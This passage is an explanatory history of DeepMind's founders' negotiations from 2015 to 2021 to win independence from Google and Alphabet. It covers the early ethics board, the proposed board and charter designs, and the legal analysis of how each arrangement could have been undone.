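# DeepMind's failed attempts to win independence from Google and Alphabet, 2015 to 2021

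## DeepMind's sale to Google and the first failed safety board

Google bought DeepMind, an artificial intelligence laboratory in London, in January 2014. DeepMind's stated goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual tasks, and its founders wanted to settle who would govern AGI before anyone built it. Between 2015 and 2021 they negotiated with Google and its later parent company, Alphabet, for a legal structure and an independent board that would keep their most powerful technology out of one corporation's sole control. Google called off the talks in April 2021.

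Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in November 2010. Hassabis, a chess prodigy from north London, had designed video games before taking a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London. There he met Legg, a New Zealander who was already preoccupied with AGI. Suleyman had known Hassabis since their school days and later led the applied division, which turned research into products for health, energy and other uses. Hassabis ran the company until August 2026, when he became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

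Google's side included its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin. Page, the chief executive at the time, built the relationship with Hassabis that led to the purchase. According to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a March 2019 article in The Economist's *1843* magazine, Page's father had studied neural networks in the 1960s, and Page said early in his career that he had built Google solely to found an AI company. Sundar Pichai, then a senior executive, became chief executive of Google in 2015 and of Alphabet in 2019. David Drummond was chief legal officer of Google and then of Alphabet.

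### The sale and its conditions

It is unclear how badly DeepMind needed a buyer. Hodson wrote that Hassabis did not need to sell, because the company had plenty of cash and he had sketched a business model in which it would design games to pay for research. DeepMind's position was less comfortable in Sebastian Mallaby's history of the company, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), as summarised in a LessWrong *Book review*. By that account, Peter Thiel, who had invested £1.4 million of DeepMind's first £2 million, had decided by late 2012 not to invest more, and Hassabis resented the time that fundraising took from science. Facebook offered more money than Google, but Hassabis turned it down because Mark Zuckerberg could not see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. He chose Google mainly because it credibly promised enough computing power.

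Both accounts can be true, since a company may have enough cash for now but no way to pay for what its founder thinks AGI will take. Mallaby is the better source on Hassabis's motives because he interviewed Hassabis at length, while Hassabis refused Hodson's interview requests. Hodson puts the sale price at $600 million, and other press reports ranged from $400 million to $650 million.

As conditions of the sale, the founders required Google to set up an ethics board to oversee the use of the technology, and not to use DeepMind's work for military purposes or surveillance. (Alex Turner, a research scientist who resigned from Google DeepMind in 2026, describes the company's later reversal on weapons in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*.) Hassabis discussed the board openly. In an interview excerpted by 9to5Google, he said people at Google needed "to be cognizant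 of" the downsides of advanced AI, though DeepMind was "still playing Atari games currently".

A contract reportedly backed the public promise. A person familiar with the transaction told Hodson that the two companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the acquisition. Senior barristers in London had drafted it. If DeepMind ever created core AGI technology, the agreement would give control of it to a governing panel called the Ethics Board, so Google could not take it over unilaterally. The same person said that the agreement gave DeepMind solid legal backing and was not a cosmetic concession. A second source, close to both companies, said that all three DeepMind founders sat on the board.

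Outsiders know little more about it. Neither company has named the other members, and nobody has published the contract. DeepMind refused to answer Hodson's detailed questions, saying only that ethics oversight had been a priority "from the earliest days". These gaps matter because a clause that hands over control of AGI depends on how the contract defines AGI and who decides that DeepMind has built it. If Google's appointees could outvote the founders, or if Google could dispute that a given system counted as AGI, the protection would be much weaker than Hodson's source believed. The account of the central terms also comes from one anonymous person, and the claim that the founders had seats comes from another.

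The board's reported powers concerned AGI, not the products DeepMind was making in the meantime, so it could exist for a long time without having anything to decide. Suleyman confirmed this emphasis in 2017, when reporters were asking about the company's use of hospital patients' data. Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups* reported him as saying that the internal ethics board dealt with the ethical questions of AGI, a problem with a horizon of 10 to 30 years.

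### The meeting at SpaceX

Elon Musk had been an early investor in DeepMind. Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, an extract from his biography of Musk, describes how Musk met Hassabis at a conference in 2012. Hassabis then visited Musk's rocket factory and told him that superintelligent machines belonged on his list of threats to humanity. Musk put $5 million into DeepMind to monitor the company. Within weeks he described it to Page, a friend of more than a decade, and found him dismissive of the danger. At Musk's birthday party in 2013, he and Page argued over whether it would matter if machines replaced people. Page thought it would be the next stage of evolution, and called Musk a "specist" for favouring his own kind.

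Musk was dismayed to hear at the end of that year that Google was about to buy DeepMind. He and the investor Luke Nosek tried to finance a rival bid. During a party in Los Angeles, Musk spent an hour in an upstairs closet on a Skype call with Hassabis and told him, "The future of AI should not be controlled by Larry." The journalist Parmy Olson told Justin Hendrix in *The Race for AI Supremacy* (2024) that Musk at one point offered to pay in Tesla stock. The founders turned him down.

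Page nevertheless agreed to create what Isaacson calls a "safety council", with Musk as a member. It met once, at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Page, Hassabis, Google's chairman Eric Schmidt, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and a few others attended. DeepMind laid out its plans. Musk came away thinking the council was "basically bullsh-t", and Isaacson records no decision from the meeting.

It is hard to see how this group could have achieved much. Musk had tried to stop the sale that the council was supposed to make safe. He and Page, probably its two most powerful members, disagreed about whether human extinction caused by machines would be a loss, so they did not agree on what the council should prevent. Musk was also about to help found a competitor, and may already have agreed to do so.

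Accounts differ on the order of events, which affects who wronged whom. Mallaby dates the meeting to August 2015. Isaacson gives no date, but he describes the meeting before Musk's conversation with President Obama in May 2015 and presents Musk's later efforts, including the new laboratory, as a response to the council's uselessness. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces an email of 25 May 2015 in which Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, told Musk that if AI was coming anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". In June, Altman sent Musk a five-part plan for an AI lab, with a governance board on which both men would sit. Musk replied "Agree on all", according to Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, a catalogue of exhibits from the 2026 trial of Musk's suit against OpenAI.

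If Mallaby's date is right, Musk met to review DeepMind's plans about two months after agreeing in writing to help start a rival. If Isaacson's sequence is right, Musk tried the council first. The emails don't mention the meeting, so they don't settle the question. Only Mallaby gives a definite date, which is some reason to prefer his version, though it also supports Hassabis's grievance. Isaacson drew heavily on Musk, who looks better if he lost faith in the council before looking elsewhere.

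OpenAI filed its papers as a nonprofit on 8 December 2015 and announced itself the same month. Lashinsky (2015) named Elon Musk and Reid Hoffman, two of the guests at SpaceX, as its backers. Musk was co-chair until February 2018 (OpenAI, 2024). Hostility to DeepMind was part of his plan for the lab. In November 2015 he proposed the name "Freemind", to mark it as the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". He testified at the trial that OpenAI existed because Page had called him a "specieist". According to Fortune (2026), he dated that exchange to 2015, two years later than Isaacson does. The judge dismissed Musk's claims (KTVU, *Live updates*).

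Hassabis was furious. In a passage quoted in the *Book review*, Mallaby writes that Musk and Hoffman had been invited in good faith, had listened to DeepMind's plans, and had then used what they heard "to double-cross him". The published emails support part of this charge. They show that Musk was committed to a competing lab by June, but not that he or Hoffman took anything in particular from the meeting. Musk had also never hidden from Hassabis that he didn't want Page to control AI.

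OpenAI's founding also undid two assumptions behind the council. The first was that the best AI researchers would gather in a single project, something like the Manhattan Project, as Hassabis had hoped. One board could have overseen that project, but not two labs racing each other. The second was that DeepMind could trust the knowledgeable outsiders in whom the council required it to confide. The outsiders best placed to judge an AI lab's plans turned out to have the money and contacts to start their own lab. DeepMind did not convene the group again.

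It is unclear from the sources whether this council was the Ethics Board of the Review Agreement. The council Isaacson describes had its first and only meeting in 2015, but Suleyman was still describing an internal ethics board in 2017, and in 2019 Hodson's source said the three founders sat on one. Either the board continued with different members after the SpaceX meeting, or the two bodies were separate from the start. No reporter has found any decision made by either body.

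### Alphabet, and DeepMind's position as a subsidiary

In August 2015, the month to which Mallaby dates the SpaceX meeting, Page announced that Google would reorganise under a new holding company. The change took effect that October. Alphabet became the owner of Google and of smaller businesses including the thermostat maker Nest, the longevity company Calico and the internet provider Google Fiber. Page became Alphabet's chief executive and Brin its president, while Pichai took over Google. The smaller businesses, which people at the company call "bets", have their own chief executives and run outside Google, but Alphabet owns them and can cut off their funding. Google Fiber went on hiatus once it became clear that a return would take decades, and Hodson found that AI researchers were privately wondering whether Ruth Porat, Alphabet's finance chief, would do the same to DeepMind.

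After the sale, DeepMind was a subsidiary, a company owned and controlled by a parent company. A subsidiary has its own directors and accounts and can sign contracts in its own name. But English company law lets shareholders remove a director by a simple majority vote, and DeepMind had only one shareholder. The founders could run the laboratory day to day with very little interference, as Hodson found they did, but they could not outvote the parent if it changed its mind. Any lasting protection had to come from a contract with the parent or a change in who owned the company. The founders had signed the Review Agreement while DeepMind was still independent, but once the sale closed, one party to that contract owned the other. Whether the agreement still gave them real power depends on its terms, which nobody has published.

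Alphabet's new structure included a recognised category of companies that belonged to the group but not to Google. DeepMind's founders could now ask for DeepMind to join them, or ask for even more independence.

### The sources

What the public knows of the talks that followed comes from a handful of reporters, none of whom has published the contracts.

Olson broke the story in The Wall Street Journal in May 2021, a few weeks after DeepMind told its staff that the talks were over. Drawing on people familiar with the founders' plans, she reported what the founders had asked for and that Google had refused. She did not say what had become of the 2014 Ethics Board, an omission The Verge noted in its summary, *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*. The Verge's article also contains the nearest thing to an official confirmation, a DeepMind spokesperson's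 statement that "of course" the company had "discussed and explored different structures within the Alphabet group" over the years. The spokesperson acknowledged the talks but disclosed none of the terms. The words "within the Alphabet group" also fit poorly with Olson's account, in which the founders wanted to escape the control of any single corporation.

Hodson spoke to 25 people, including current and former employees and investors, most of whom were not authorised to talk and did so anonymously. These interviews support the portrait of the company better than they support the account of the Review Agreement. Hodson wrote during the negotiations but did not report them, which suggests that few people inside DeepMind knew about them or were willing to discuss them.

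Olson returned to the subject in her book *Supremacy* (2024), for which she interviewed people who had worked at DeepMind and at OpenAI. She told Hendrix that DeepMind's little-known attempt to break away was one of her reasons for writing it. The book describes the founders' plans in far more detail than the newspaper report does. The two have the same author and may well share informants, so neither independently confirms the other.

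Mallaby had the best inside access. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series* describes his book as based on extensive interviews with Hassabis and conversations with collaborators and critics. Mallaby can report what Hassabis says he wanted and felt, which Hodson could not. But Hassabis was recalling a negotiation he had lost years earlier to a company that still employed him. He had reasons to make the defeat look sensible, so his account of his motives needs checking against what he did at the time.

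## The negotiations from 2015 to 2021

In 2015, while Page was reorganising the business into Alphabet, Don Harrison, Google's head of deal-making, became the first to suggest that DeepMind leave Google. He proposed making it one of Alphabet's "bets". The founders wanted much more independence than that, and the talks that followed, which DeepMind code-named Project Mario, lasted about six years.

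Most of the dates up to 2018 come from Mallaby's *How Demis Hassabis Went From Idealist to Realist*, published by Colossus in March 2026. Mallaby talked with Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*.

Olson also traces the talks to an offer from DeepMind's parent company. In November 2024 she told the podcast Keen On America that the founders "were told" they could spin out, as the life-sciences company Verily and the driverless-car company Waymo did. A Reuters investigation, *Google's top AI executive seeks the profound over profits and the "prosaic"* (Dastin, 2025), reports nearly the opposite. Three people familiar with the effort said that Hassabis wanted DeepMind to become a standalone unit after the reorganisation. They said Alphabet executives, including Porat,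 opposed this because AI was too strategic, and told Hassabis that a spin-off was out of the question.

These versions can be reconciled if Alphabet's executives disagreed with one another. Harrison and Page may have been willing to let DeepMind go when Porat was not. Dastin gives no exact date for the refusal, and it can't have been final, since Google kept negotiating until 2021. The versions may also describe different arrangements. Olson uses "spinning out" for what happened to Verily and Waymo, which left Google but stayed inside Alphabet. The term can also mean a separation that leaves the old owner with a small stake or none. An executive who accepted the first arrangement but refused the second could appear in one account as a supporter of DeepMind's independence and in another as an opponent.

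### The 2016 term sheet

According to Mallaby, five rounds of negotiation with Page led to a term sheet in 2016. A term sheet sets out the main points of a deal so that lawyers can draft the contracts. Usually, neither side is bound until both sign those contracts.

Page was a friendly counterpart for the founders. Olson told Keen On America that he and Hassabis had "a very special bond" and that Page allowed DeepMind so much independence because he trusted what Hassabis was doing. DeepMind had also given Alphabet a major success in March 2016, when its program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, by four games to one in Seoul. A person familiar with the finances told Dastin that Hassabis had promised the winner $1 million without Google's approval, and that Alphabet's finance staff had to scramble to send the money. The sum was trivial for Google,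 but the episode suggests that Hassabis already behaved like the head of a separate company.

In November 2016 the plan ran into objections, and the contracts that should have followed the term sheet never did. Page's agreement was less decisive than it had seemed. He and Brin together held a majority of the votes in Alphabet, so hardly anyone could have overruled them. But Page had handed the running of Google to Pichai the year before, and Google was the company DeepMind wanted to leave. The deal still needed the cooperation of people who would have to live with the result, and Page evidently did not force it on them.

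### Pichai's plan and the meeting at Aviemore

The talks moved to California in January 2017. One meeting took place at Asilomar, a conference centre where researchers had gathered that month to discuss the dangers of AI, and another at Google's headquarters in Mountain View. Pichai now had his own plan, which was to split DeepMind in two.

A split would have let Google make different arrangements for different parts of DeepMind. The obvious place to divide the company was between its research laboratory, which was working towards AGI and had nothing to sell, and the applied division under Suleyman, which did work that Google could use at once, such as cutting the energy consumption of its data centres. But the two would have been hard to keep separate. A learning method that researchers developed on games might be running in a data centre a year later, and DeepMind and Google would then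 have had to agree whether it belonged to the protected half of DeepMind or to Google. An arrangement meant to keep AGI out of Google's sole control would have depended on how they settled many such small cases, long before anyone built AGI.

In June 2017 the founders took their staff to Aviemore, a resort in the Scottish Highlands, and announced that DeepMind would become a "global interest company". This was their own term for a company run in the public interest under a board that included outsiders. Olson told Keen On America that the entire staff flew up for the retreat. Three people familiar with the event told Dastin that Hassabis and other leaders said they planned to break away from Google.

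Ten days later Google produced a heavily altered draft. The founders had therefore announced a structure before the two sides had agreed on its text, whatever Google's executives had said beforehand. They may have believed the deal was done. They may also have hoped that an announcement would make it harder to undo. If so, they put pressure on themselves rather than on Google, because Hassabis had told his whole company that it was leaving, while Google's executives lost little by changing a draft that the public had never seen.

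Olson gave a different order of events on Keen On America, saying that the founders announced the plan to the staff, then proposed it to Google, and Google said yes. She was compressing several years into about a minute of conversation, and Mallaby's version, with its interval of ten days, is more precise. The announcement also looks less naive in his version, because by June 2017 the founders had been negotiating for well over a year and had already had one term sheet.

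The campaign for independence seems to have affected what DeepMind worked on. People aware of Hassabis's efforts told Dastin that he looked for more ways for DeepMind to make its mark to help the push for autonomy, and three people said he told staff to choose problems big enough to win a Nobel Prize. Olson said on Keen On America that the company measured success by whether it won two or three Nobels in ten years. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, brought Hassabis a share of the 2024 chemistry prize. The negotiations should not get the credit for that, since he had wanted to use AI for science since before the sale. A Google spokesperson told Dastin that a Nobel had "never been an end in itself".

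### The $15 billion term sheet

The plan was presented to Alphabet's board of directors in early 2018. Google then signed a term sheet, which was the closest the founders came to independence. Olson, who learned of the document while reporting *Supremacy*, told Keen On America that Google agreed to fund the new organisation with $15 billion over ten years, "as a kind of endowment".

That was the best offer the founders obtained, and at $1.5 billion a year it was generous at the time. The annual payment would have been roughly four times DeepMind's 2017 loss, which was £282 million by Hodson's figures, and more than twice the 2019 loss of £477 million, or about $660 million, that The Verge cited in *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*. DeepMind's spending later outgrew that amount. British company filings show that it used more than $9.6 billion of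 Google's capital for operating expenses in the five years to the end of 2024, as Dastin reported, or over $1.9 billion a year. An independent DeepMind might have spent less, because Google merged its own research group, Google Brain, with DeepMind in 2023, but the money would probably still have run short before the ten years were up.

A company doesn't usually sign a $15 billion commitment just to placate a subsidiary, so the signature is good evidence that some people at Google were serious about the deal. The founders had also begun to recruit a board. Olson told Hendrix that they approached Barack Obama, Al Gore and people connected with the United Nations and various universities, and that some of them agreed to serve. She did not say which ones, or when.

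However, no reporter has described a final contract. An agreement on how much Google would pay leaves hard questions for the contract to settle, such as what Google could still do with the technology it was paying for and who would decide that a system counted as AGI. Olson said on Keen On America that DeepMind proposed all this and "Google said, yes". That is a fair description of the term sheet, but it is too strong if it means that Google had bound itself to let DeepMind go.

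Mallaby places the collapse after April 2018, when John Giannandrea, who ran both search and AI at Google, left for Apple. Losing its most senior AI executive to a competitor may have made Google more reluctant to let its most celebrated AI laboratory go as well. But his departure can hardly have been the only cause. Objections had held up the first term sheet in November 2016, while he was still in the job, and Google had rewritten the Aviemore plan within days. His leaving more likely strengthened people at Google who had opposed the separation from the start.

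The founders' fallback was to leave Google and start again with outside money. Reid Hoffman, an investor, had pledged some of it to them. Neither term sheet included his pledge, so it gave DeepMind no contractual right to leave when the deal failed.

### From the collapse to April 2021

Reporters have found out much less about the next three years. Mallaby's dated sequence of offers and drafts stops in 2018, and the later record consists of a few events around the talks and Olson's account of how they ended.

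The first of those events was a setback for the founders. On 8 November 2018 Google announced its own health division, Google Health. Five days later DeepMind said that the team behind Streams, its app for warning hospital doctors that a patient was deteriorating, would join the new division. So within months of the failed deal, Google was absorbing part of Suleyman's applied division, while the structure of the rest was still under discussion. Hodson singled out the episode as raising doubts about how long DeepMind could stay independent.

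Hodson wrote in March 2019 that the question of who controlled DeepMind was "coming to a crunch point" because the founders and early employees were nearing their earn-out, the date after which they could leave with their full payment from the sale. Hassabis's stock was probably worth around £100 million. A source close to the company suggested that Alphabet had pushed the founders' earn-outs back by two years.

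The timing of Hodson's article implies that the original date was about five years after the sale. If so, a two-year delay would have run until early 2021, within a few months of the end of the talks. No source connects the delay to the talks, and the only source for the delay is one anonymous person. But if the account is true, the founders had a strong financial reason to stay while Google was letting the negotiations drift. Hodson thought Hassabis was unlikely to leave anyway, since he cared about money only as a means to his work. Three AI engineers had left since the start of that year, a small number but unusual for DeepMind.

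Around the same time, Hassabis turned down another proposal to limit one company's control over AGI. According to people who spoke to Dastin, an OpenAI executive suggested over dinner in Silicon Valley that if either lab got close to AGI, it should tell the other, and the two teams should then work together so that neither cut corners on safety. Hassabis preferred DeepMind to go ahead on its own. He had reasons to distrust OpenAI, and Google would presumably have had a say in any pact, but his refusal suggests that he wanted independence from Google more than he wanted to share control with a competitor.

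The people involved in the negotiations were also changing. Suleyman went on leave from DeepMind in 2019 and moved to Google. In December of that year, Page stepped down as Alphabet's chief executive. Pichai, who had wanted to split DeepMind in two, took over the job while continuing to run Google. The founders could no longer hope that Page would overrule Google's management. Olson told Keen On America that Hassabis's link to Alphabet's chief executive had been very important to DeepMind's position, and that he lost it when Page left.

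In Olson's account, Google reversed itself during the Covid pandemic. The founders considered the signed term sheet settled and were waiting for the separation when Google's executives told Hassabis that they would not let DeepMind spin out and would tie it more closely to Google. Olson did not know which executive delivered the news but assumed it was Pichai, which is plausible given his position.

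This is hard to reconcile with Mallaby's version. If the deal collapsed in 2018, Google can't have broken it off two or three years later, and the founders can't have spent the time in between just waiting for it to take effect. Most likely, the 2018 deal failed and the talks continued over terms that nobody has reported in detail. People lower down in DeepMind, who had heard the plan announced at Aviemore and never heard it withdrawn, would have experienced this as one long wait followed by a sudden refusal. Hassabis, who saw the drafts, would have dated the failure earlier. Olson interviewed many former employees and Mallaby had access to Hassabis, so each account may accurately reflect what its sources experienced.

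Google behaved worse in Olson's account than in Mallaby's. In her account, it signed an agreement in principle, let the founders rely on it for years and then went back on its word. In his, a deal fell through in the ordinary way and Google was slow to say that there would not be another. Mallaby's dates for 2018 deserve more weight, because he ties the collapse to an event that anyone can check. The best evidence for the end of the talks is Olson's reporting from May 2021, when the story was news. Her memory of the dates had slipped by 2024, when she said on Keen On America that the final staff meeting was in April "of 2020 or 2021" and dated Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind to 2015.

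Contemporary reports establish that the talks ended in 2021. Singh (2021) writes in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, a summary of Olson's Wall Street Journal story dated 21 May 2021, that Google called off the talks "late last month", meaning the end of April. Google may well have decided some time earlier, and Hassabis may have known before he told his staff.

He told them on a video call. According to Singh, DeepMind's leaders had proposed options including a partial spin-out and a legal structure like those nonprofits use, and Google had rejected both, reasoning that they made no financial sense after all it had spent. A partial spin-out was a smaller request than the independence announced at Aviemore, since Google would have kept a share of the company. If it was a late proposal, the founders had lowered their demands and still got nothing, but the reports do not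 give the order of the proposals.

Hassabis also announced that, instead of an independent board, an ethics board staffed mostly by senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work. Olson identified it as the Advanced Technology Review Council, reportedly Google's highest review body, according to The Verge. Four years earlier, the staff had flown to Scotland to hear that outsiders would help govern their technology. Olson told Keen On America that the vast majority of people at DeepMind were "very, very disappointed".

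A few days after the Journal's story, a DeepMind spokesperson acknowledged the talks in a statement to The Verge and said that the company "could not be prouder" to be pursuing its mission while continuing to have "both operational autonomy and Alphabet's full support". The founders had had operational autonomy since 2014. In six years of negotiation they had sought legal control of what the laboratory might one day build, which the statement did not mention.

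## The founders' case for independence and the structures they proposed

The founders sought legal control because they thought AGI would matter to far more people than Google's shareholders. In *AI can be an extraordinary force for good*, an extract from his book *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman (2023) recalled thinking that replicating human intelligence "wasn't just profitable business as usual but a seismic shift for humanity". A former executive told Olson that some managers said they probably wouldn't need to worry about raising money in the next few years, because AGI would abolish the economy. Olson repeated the story to Hendrix and added that Hassabis always put AGI five to ten years away. Anyone who believed this would have found it strange to let one company's management decide how AGI was used.

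Alphabet's directors answer to its shareholders. Olson told Hendrix that this was a big reason for the attempted spin-out, because technology companies could now reshape jobs, education, healthcare and even warfare, yet they were "only really accountable to shareholders", and no regulator properly supervised AI.

This argument about corporate power would hold even if AGI always did as it was told, because an obedient AGI would make its owner more powerful. That was the part of the case Suleyman cared about. In 2023 he told 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit with a podcast, that talk of superintelligence had been premature even in 2020 and had isolated people whom the founders wanted on their side. Hassabis, who had warned Musk about superintelligent machines in 2012, took the danger of a disobedient AGI more seriously, but the two could still want the same board.

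The founders could want independence without thinking badly of Google. Suleyman called it "sort of well-intentioned" but also a traditional bureaucracy, and said of outside oversight, "Naturally, power doesn't want that." Page's goodwill protected DeepMind only while he was in charge. The promised ethics board did not reassure the founders for long, and it was a poor basis for trust if insiders could disagree about whether it existed. Olson told Keen On America that the board "never actually happened", although Hodson's sources believed in 2019 that it existed.

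It also made sense to settle the matter early. While AGI is hypothetical, nobody knows what it is worth, so an owner can sign away control of it fairly easily. Once a system worked, Google would have had a strong reason to keep control of it, and any executive who gave that up would have had to justify the decision to shareholders.

The argument only supports giving someone outside Google the power to stop Google from using AGI as it likes. It doesn't show that DeepMind should leave Google, still less that its founders should go on running it. To get from an outside check to independence, the founders had to add that Alphabet, as sole shareholder, could dismiss any outsiders who joined DeepMind's board. An outside check therefore required a change in DeepMind's ownership, or at least in the rights attached to it. The argument also applied to the founders. If no single company should control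 AGI, an independent DeepMind shouldn't either, so a great deal depended on who would have authority over Hassabis.

### The 3-3-3 board

One proposal was a board of nine, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. If each director had one vote and a simple majority decided, a motion would need five votes. DeepMind's and Alphabet's members could then pass a motion together without the independents. If the two sides disagreed, whichever persuaded two of the three independents would win.

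Even one biased independent would have made a large difference. If each independent is equally likely to take either side, DeepMind wins half of its disputes with Alphabet. If one always votes with Alphabet, DeepMind needs both of the others, and its chance falls to a quarter. If two always vote with Alphabet, DeepMind loses every time, although the board still nominally has three independents. Independents who always vote with DeepMind would shift the odds by the same amount in its favor.

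An empty seat could matter just as much, because with only two independents the board could split four to four. A tied motion would fail unless the chair had a casting vote. A tie would then stop Google from using a system if it needed the board's permission, but let it go ahead if it could use the system unless the board objected.

The power to appoint and remove the independent directors mattered more than any ordinary seat. If Alphabet and DeepMind had to agree on each appointment, either could have kept a seat empty by rejecting every candidate. If the independent directors chose their own successors, neither company could have packed the board, but nobody could have corrected a bad choice. The power to remove directors matters even when nobody uses it, because a director who can lose a seat over one vote will probably think about that before voting.

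A 3-3-3 board would also have needed protection from Alphabet's power to remove directors as a shareholder. Lawyers can provide this by creating separate classes of shares, each with the right to appoint some of the directors. They can also write articles of association that multiply a director's votes when shareholders try to remove him, which the House of Lords accepted in *Bushell v Faith* in 1970. Without such protection, Alphabet could have lost a board vote five to four and begun replacing the five directors who opposed it the next day.

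### A company without shareholders

The founders' more radical proposal was a company without shareholders. Section 3 of Britain's *Companies Act 2006* (vLex, 2006) distinguishes two kinds of limited company. In a company limited by shares, the members are shareholders and are liable only for whatever they have not yet paid for their shares. In a company limited by guarantee, the members promise to contribute a fixed amount, often £1, if the company is wound up while they are members or within a year after they leave.

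Members of a guarantee company have the same control over it as shareholders have over an ordinary company, including the power to elect and dismiss directors and change the constitution. But Company Law Club's *Companies Limited by Guarantee* explains that members have nothing to sell, and that nobody can own the company as shareholders own theirs. If DeepMind had become a guarantee company, no one could have taken it over by buying it. No statute forbids a guarantee company to distribute profits, but its articles of association (the company's rulebook) usually restrict distributions, both while the company is running and when it closes.

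Under this form, DeepMind's independence would have depended on who its members were. If Google had been the only member, it could have appointed and dismissed the directors exactly as before. In many British charities the directors are the only members, so the board in effect elects itself. That arrangement would have kept Google from controlling DeepMind's board, but it would also have left the board answerable to nobody.

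The other protection was to be a charter, which in English law would mean provisions in the company's articles. Directors of an ordinary company must promote its success for the benefit of its members, and in doing so must consider the long term, employees, suppliers, customers, the community and the environment. In its statement for the 2024 financial year, DeepMind reported that its directors had considered every factor the statute lists. A duty only to consider other people would therefore have changed very little.

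A stated purpose would have changed more. If a company exists for a purpose other than its members' benefit, the same section of the Act requires its directors to promote that purpose. If DeepMind's articles had named the safe development of AGI as its purpose, a director who voted for a dangerous but lucrative release could no longer have defended the vote by pointing to the owner's profits. The company can sue a director who breaks this duty, and a member can sometimes sue on its behalf, but the public can't. Enforcing a charter written for the benefit of humanity would therefore have depended on a few members being willing to go to court.

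Britain already had a legal form that deals with part of this problem, the community interest company. Such a company has to satisfy a regulator that it benefits the community, and an "asset lock" prevents it from transferring assets for less than they are worth, except to a similar body or for the community's benefit. It may be limited by guarantee or by shares. If limited by shares, it can pay out up to 35 per cent of its distributable profits as dividends, according to ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, and the rest must go back into the business or to the community.

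This structure would have appealed to DeepMind because Alphabet could have kept shares and a limited return. But the asset lock would have made it hard to license technology to Google on generous terms, and Google would have been paying for a company overseen by a British regulator. An ordinary company limited by guarantee has neither the lock nor the regulator. Its founders can set whatever terms they like, and its members can change them later.

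### The global interest company

The global interest company that the founders announced at Aviemore was a guarantee company with a particular charter, funding and board. Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that the law would have required the company to consider all its stakeholders when making decisions, and that its charter would have included an ethics and safety mission for the development of AGI. He said it would also have been able to spend "vast amounts" of its income on scientific and social goals. Olson has called it both a "global interest corporation" and a "general interest corporation", and compared it to the United Nations or a non-governmental organisation.

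*The Coming Wave* makes the same case in general terms. Its definition of containing a technology includes "new governance and ownership models" (quoted in akos.ma's notes on the book). Suleyman believes the best way forward is to "reconcile profit and social purpose in hybrid organizational structures" (quoted in a review by Hurt, 2023). The DeepMind plan was an early and very large attempt at such a hybrid.

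Google was to get a licence to DeepMind's technology in return for its support, while DeepMind kept ownership. DeepMind could then have let Google use its methods in search, advertising and data centres while its own board decided what to do with AGI. But the two sides needed the licence to cover different things. If it permanently covered everything DeepMind made, Google could have used AGI even though the board owned it. If it excluded AGI, Google would have been paying for a laboratory without getting the result it most wanted. Someone would also have had to decide when the exclusion began, a problem that Pichai's plan to split DeepMind also raised.

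The money had a similar weakness. Google's $15 billion, if spent as it arrived in ten annual payments of $1.5 billion, would have left nothing in the eleventh year. A conventional endowment of the same size, paid at once and invested at a return of 4.4 per cent a year, would have covered a loss the size of DeepMind's in 2019 indefinitely. A guarantee company can't sell shares to replace a lost backer, so it depends on grants, loans and earnings. DeepMind's main customers were other Alphabet companies. Hodson found that it billed them £54 million in 2017, when its staff alone cost £200 million.

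The founders wanted people of great public standing as the independent trustees. Besides Obama and Gore, their candidates included Angela Kane, a German diplomat and former UN high representative for disarmament. Google would have found it embarrassing to overrule or dismiss a former president, and a disarmament official knows how institutions try to restrain dangerous technology. But none of the three was an AI researcher, so they would have relied on DeepMind's staff to tell them what a system could do. Gore had also advised Google in its early years and was a director of Apple.

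Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that Alphabet "got cold feet" after Google's outside ethics council fell apart within days of its launch, because executives expected the same to happen to a global interest company. The council collapsed in April 2019, so its collapse can't explain why the previous year's deal failed. It could explain why Google became less willing to consider whatever was still under discussion, and his account suggests that a version of the plan survived into 2019. The explanation is also convenient for Suleyman, who had spent two years setting up the council and blamed its critics for the outcome.

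### Who could have undone each arrangement

The designs differ most in how easily someone could have reversed them.

| Design | Who appoints directors | Who owns the technology | Who pays | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wholly owned subsidiary | Alphabet | Alphabet, through DeepMind, subject to the 2014 agreement on AGI | Alphabet | Alphabet |
| 3-3-3 board, with Alphabet still the shareholder | DeepMind and Alphabet choose three each; the independents depend on the agreed rule | DeepMind, which Alphabet still owns | Alphabet | Alphabet, unless share classes or special votes protect the seats |
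| Guarantee company | The members, or whoever the articles name | The company | Donors, lenders and customers | Three-quarters of the members' votes, unless the articles demand more |
| Global interest company | The members or trustees, under the charter | DeepMind, with a licence to Google | Google, for ten years | The members, within the charter's limits; Google could also stop paying |

Members with three-quarters of the votes can normally change a British company's articles. The founders could have made the important clauses harder to change, for example by requiring the consent of a particular trustee. Even then, the Companies Act lets the members change such a clause if all of them agree, so the best protection would have been to have at least one member whom neither Google nor the founders could easily persuade.

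A company limited by guarantee can't convert into one limited by shares, so its members couldn't have voted to issue stock and sell it. They could still have tried to sell the company's technology to another company, and only a restriction on such sales in the charter would have stopped them.

The global interest company would have given DeepMind the strongest legal protection of these designs, but DeepMind would still have depended on Google for money. Google's surest way out of the arrangement would have been to stop paying. DeepMind could have sued, but it would have been losing hundreds of millions of pounds a year while the case went on. A company in that position tends to settle, and Google could have asked for a wider licence as part of the settlement.

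### The founders' own interests

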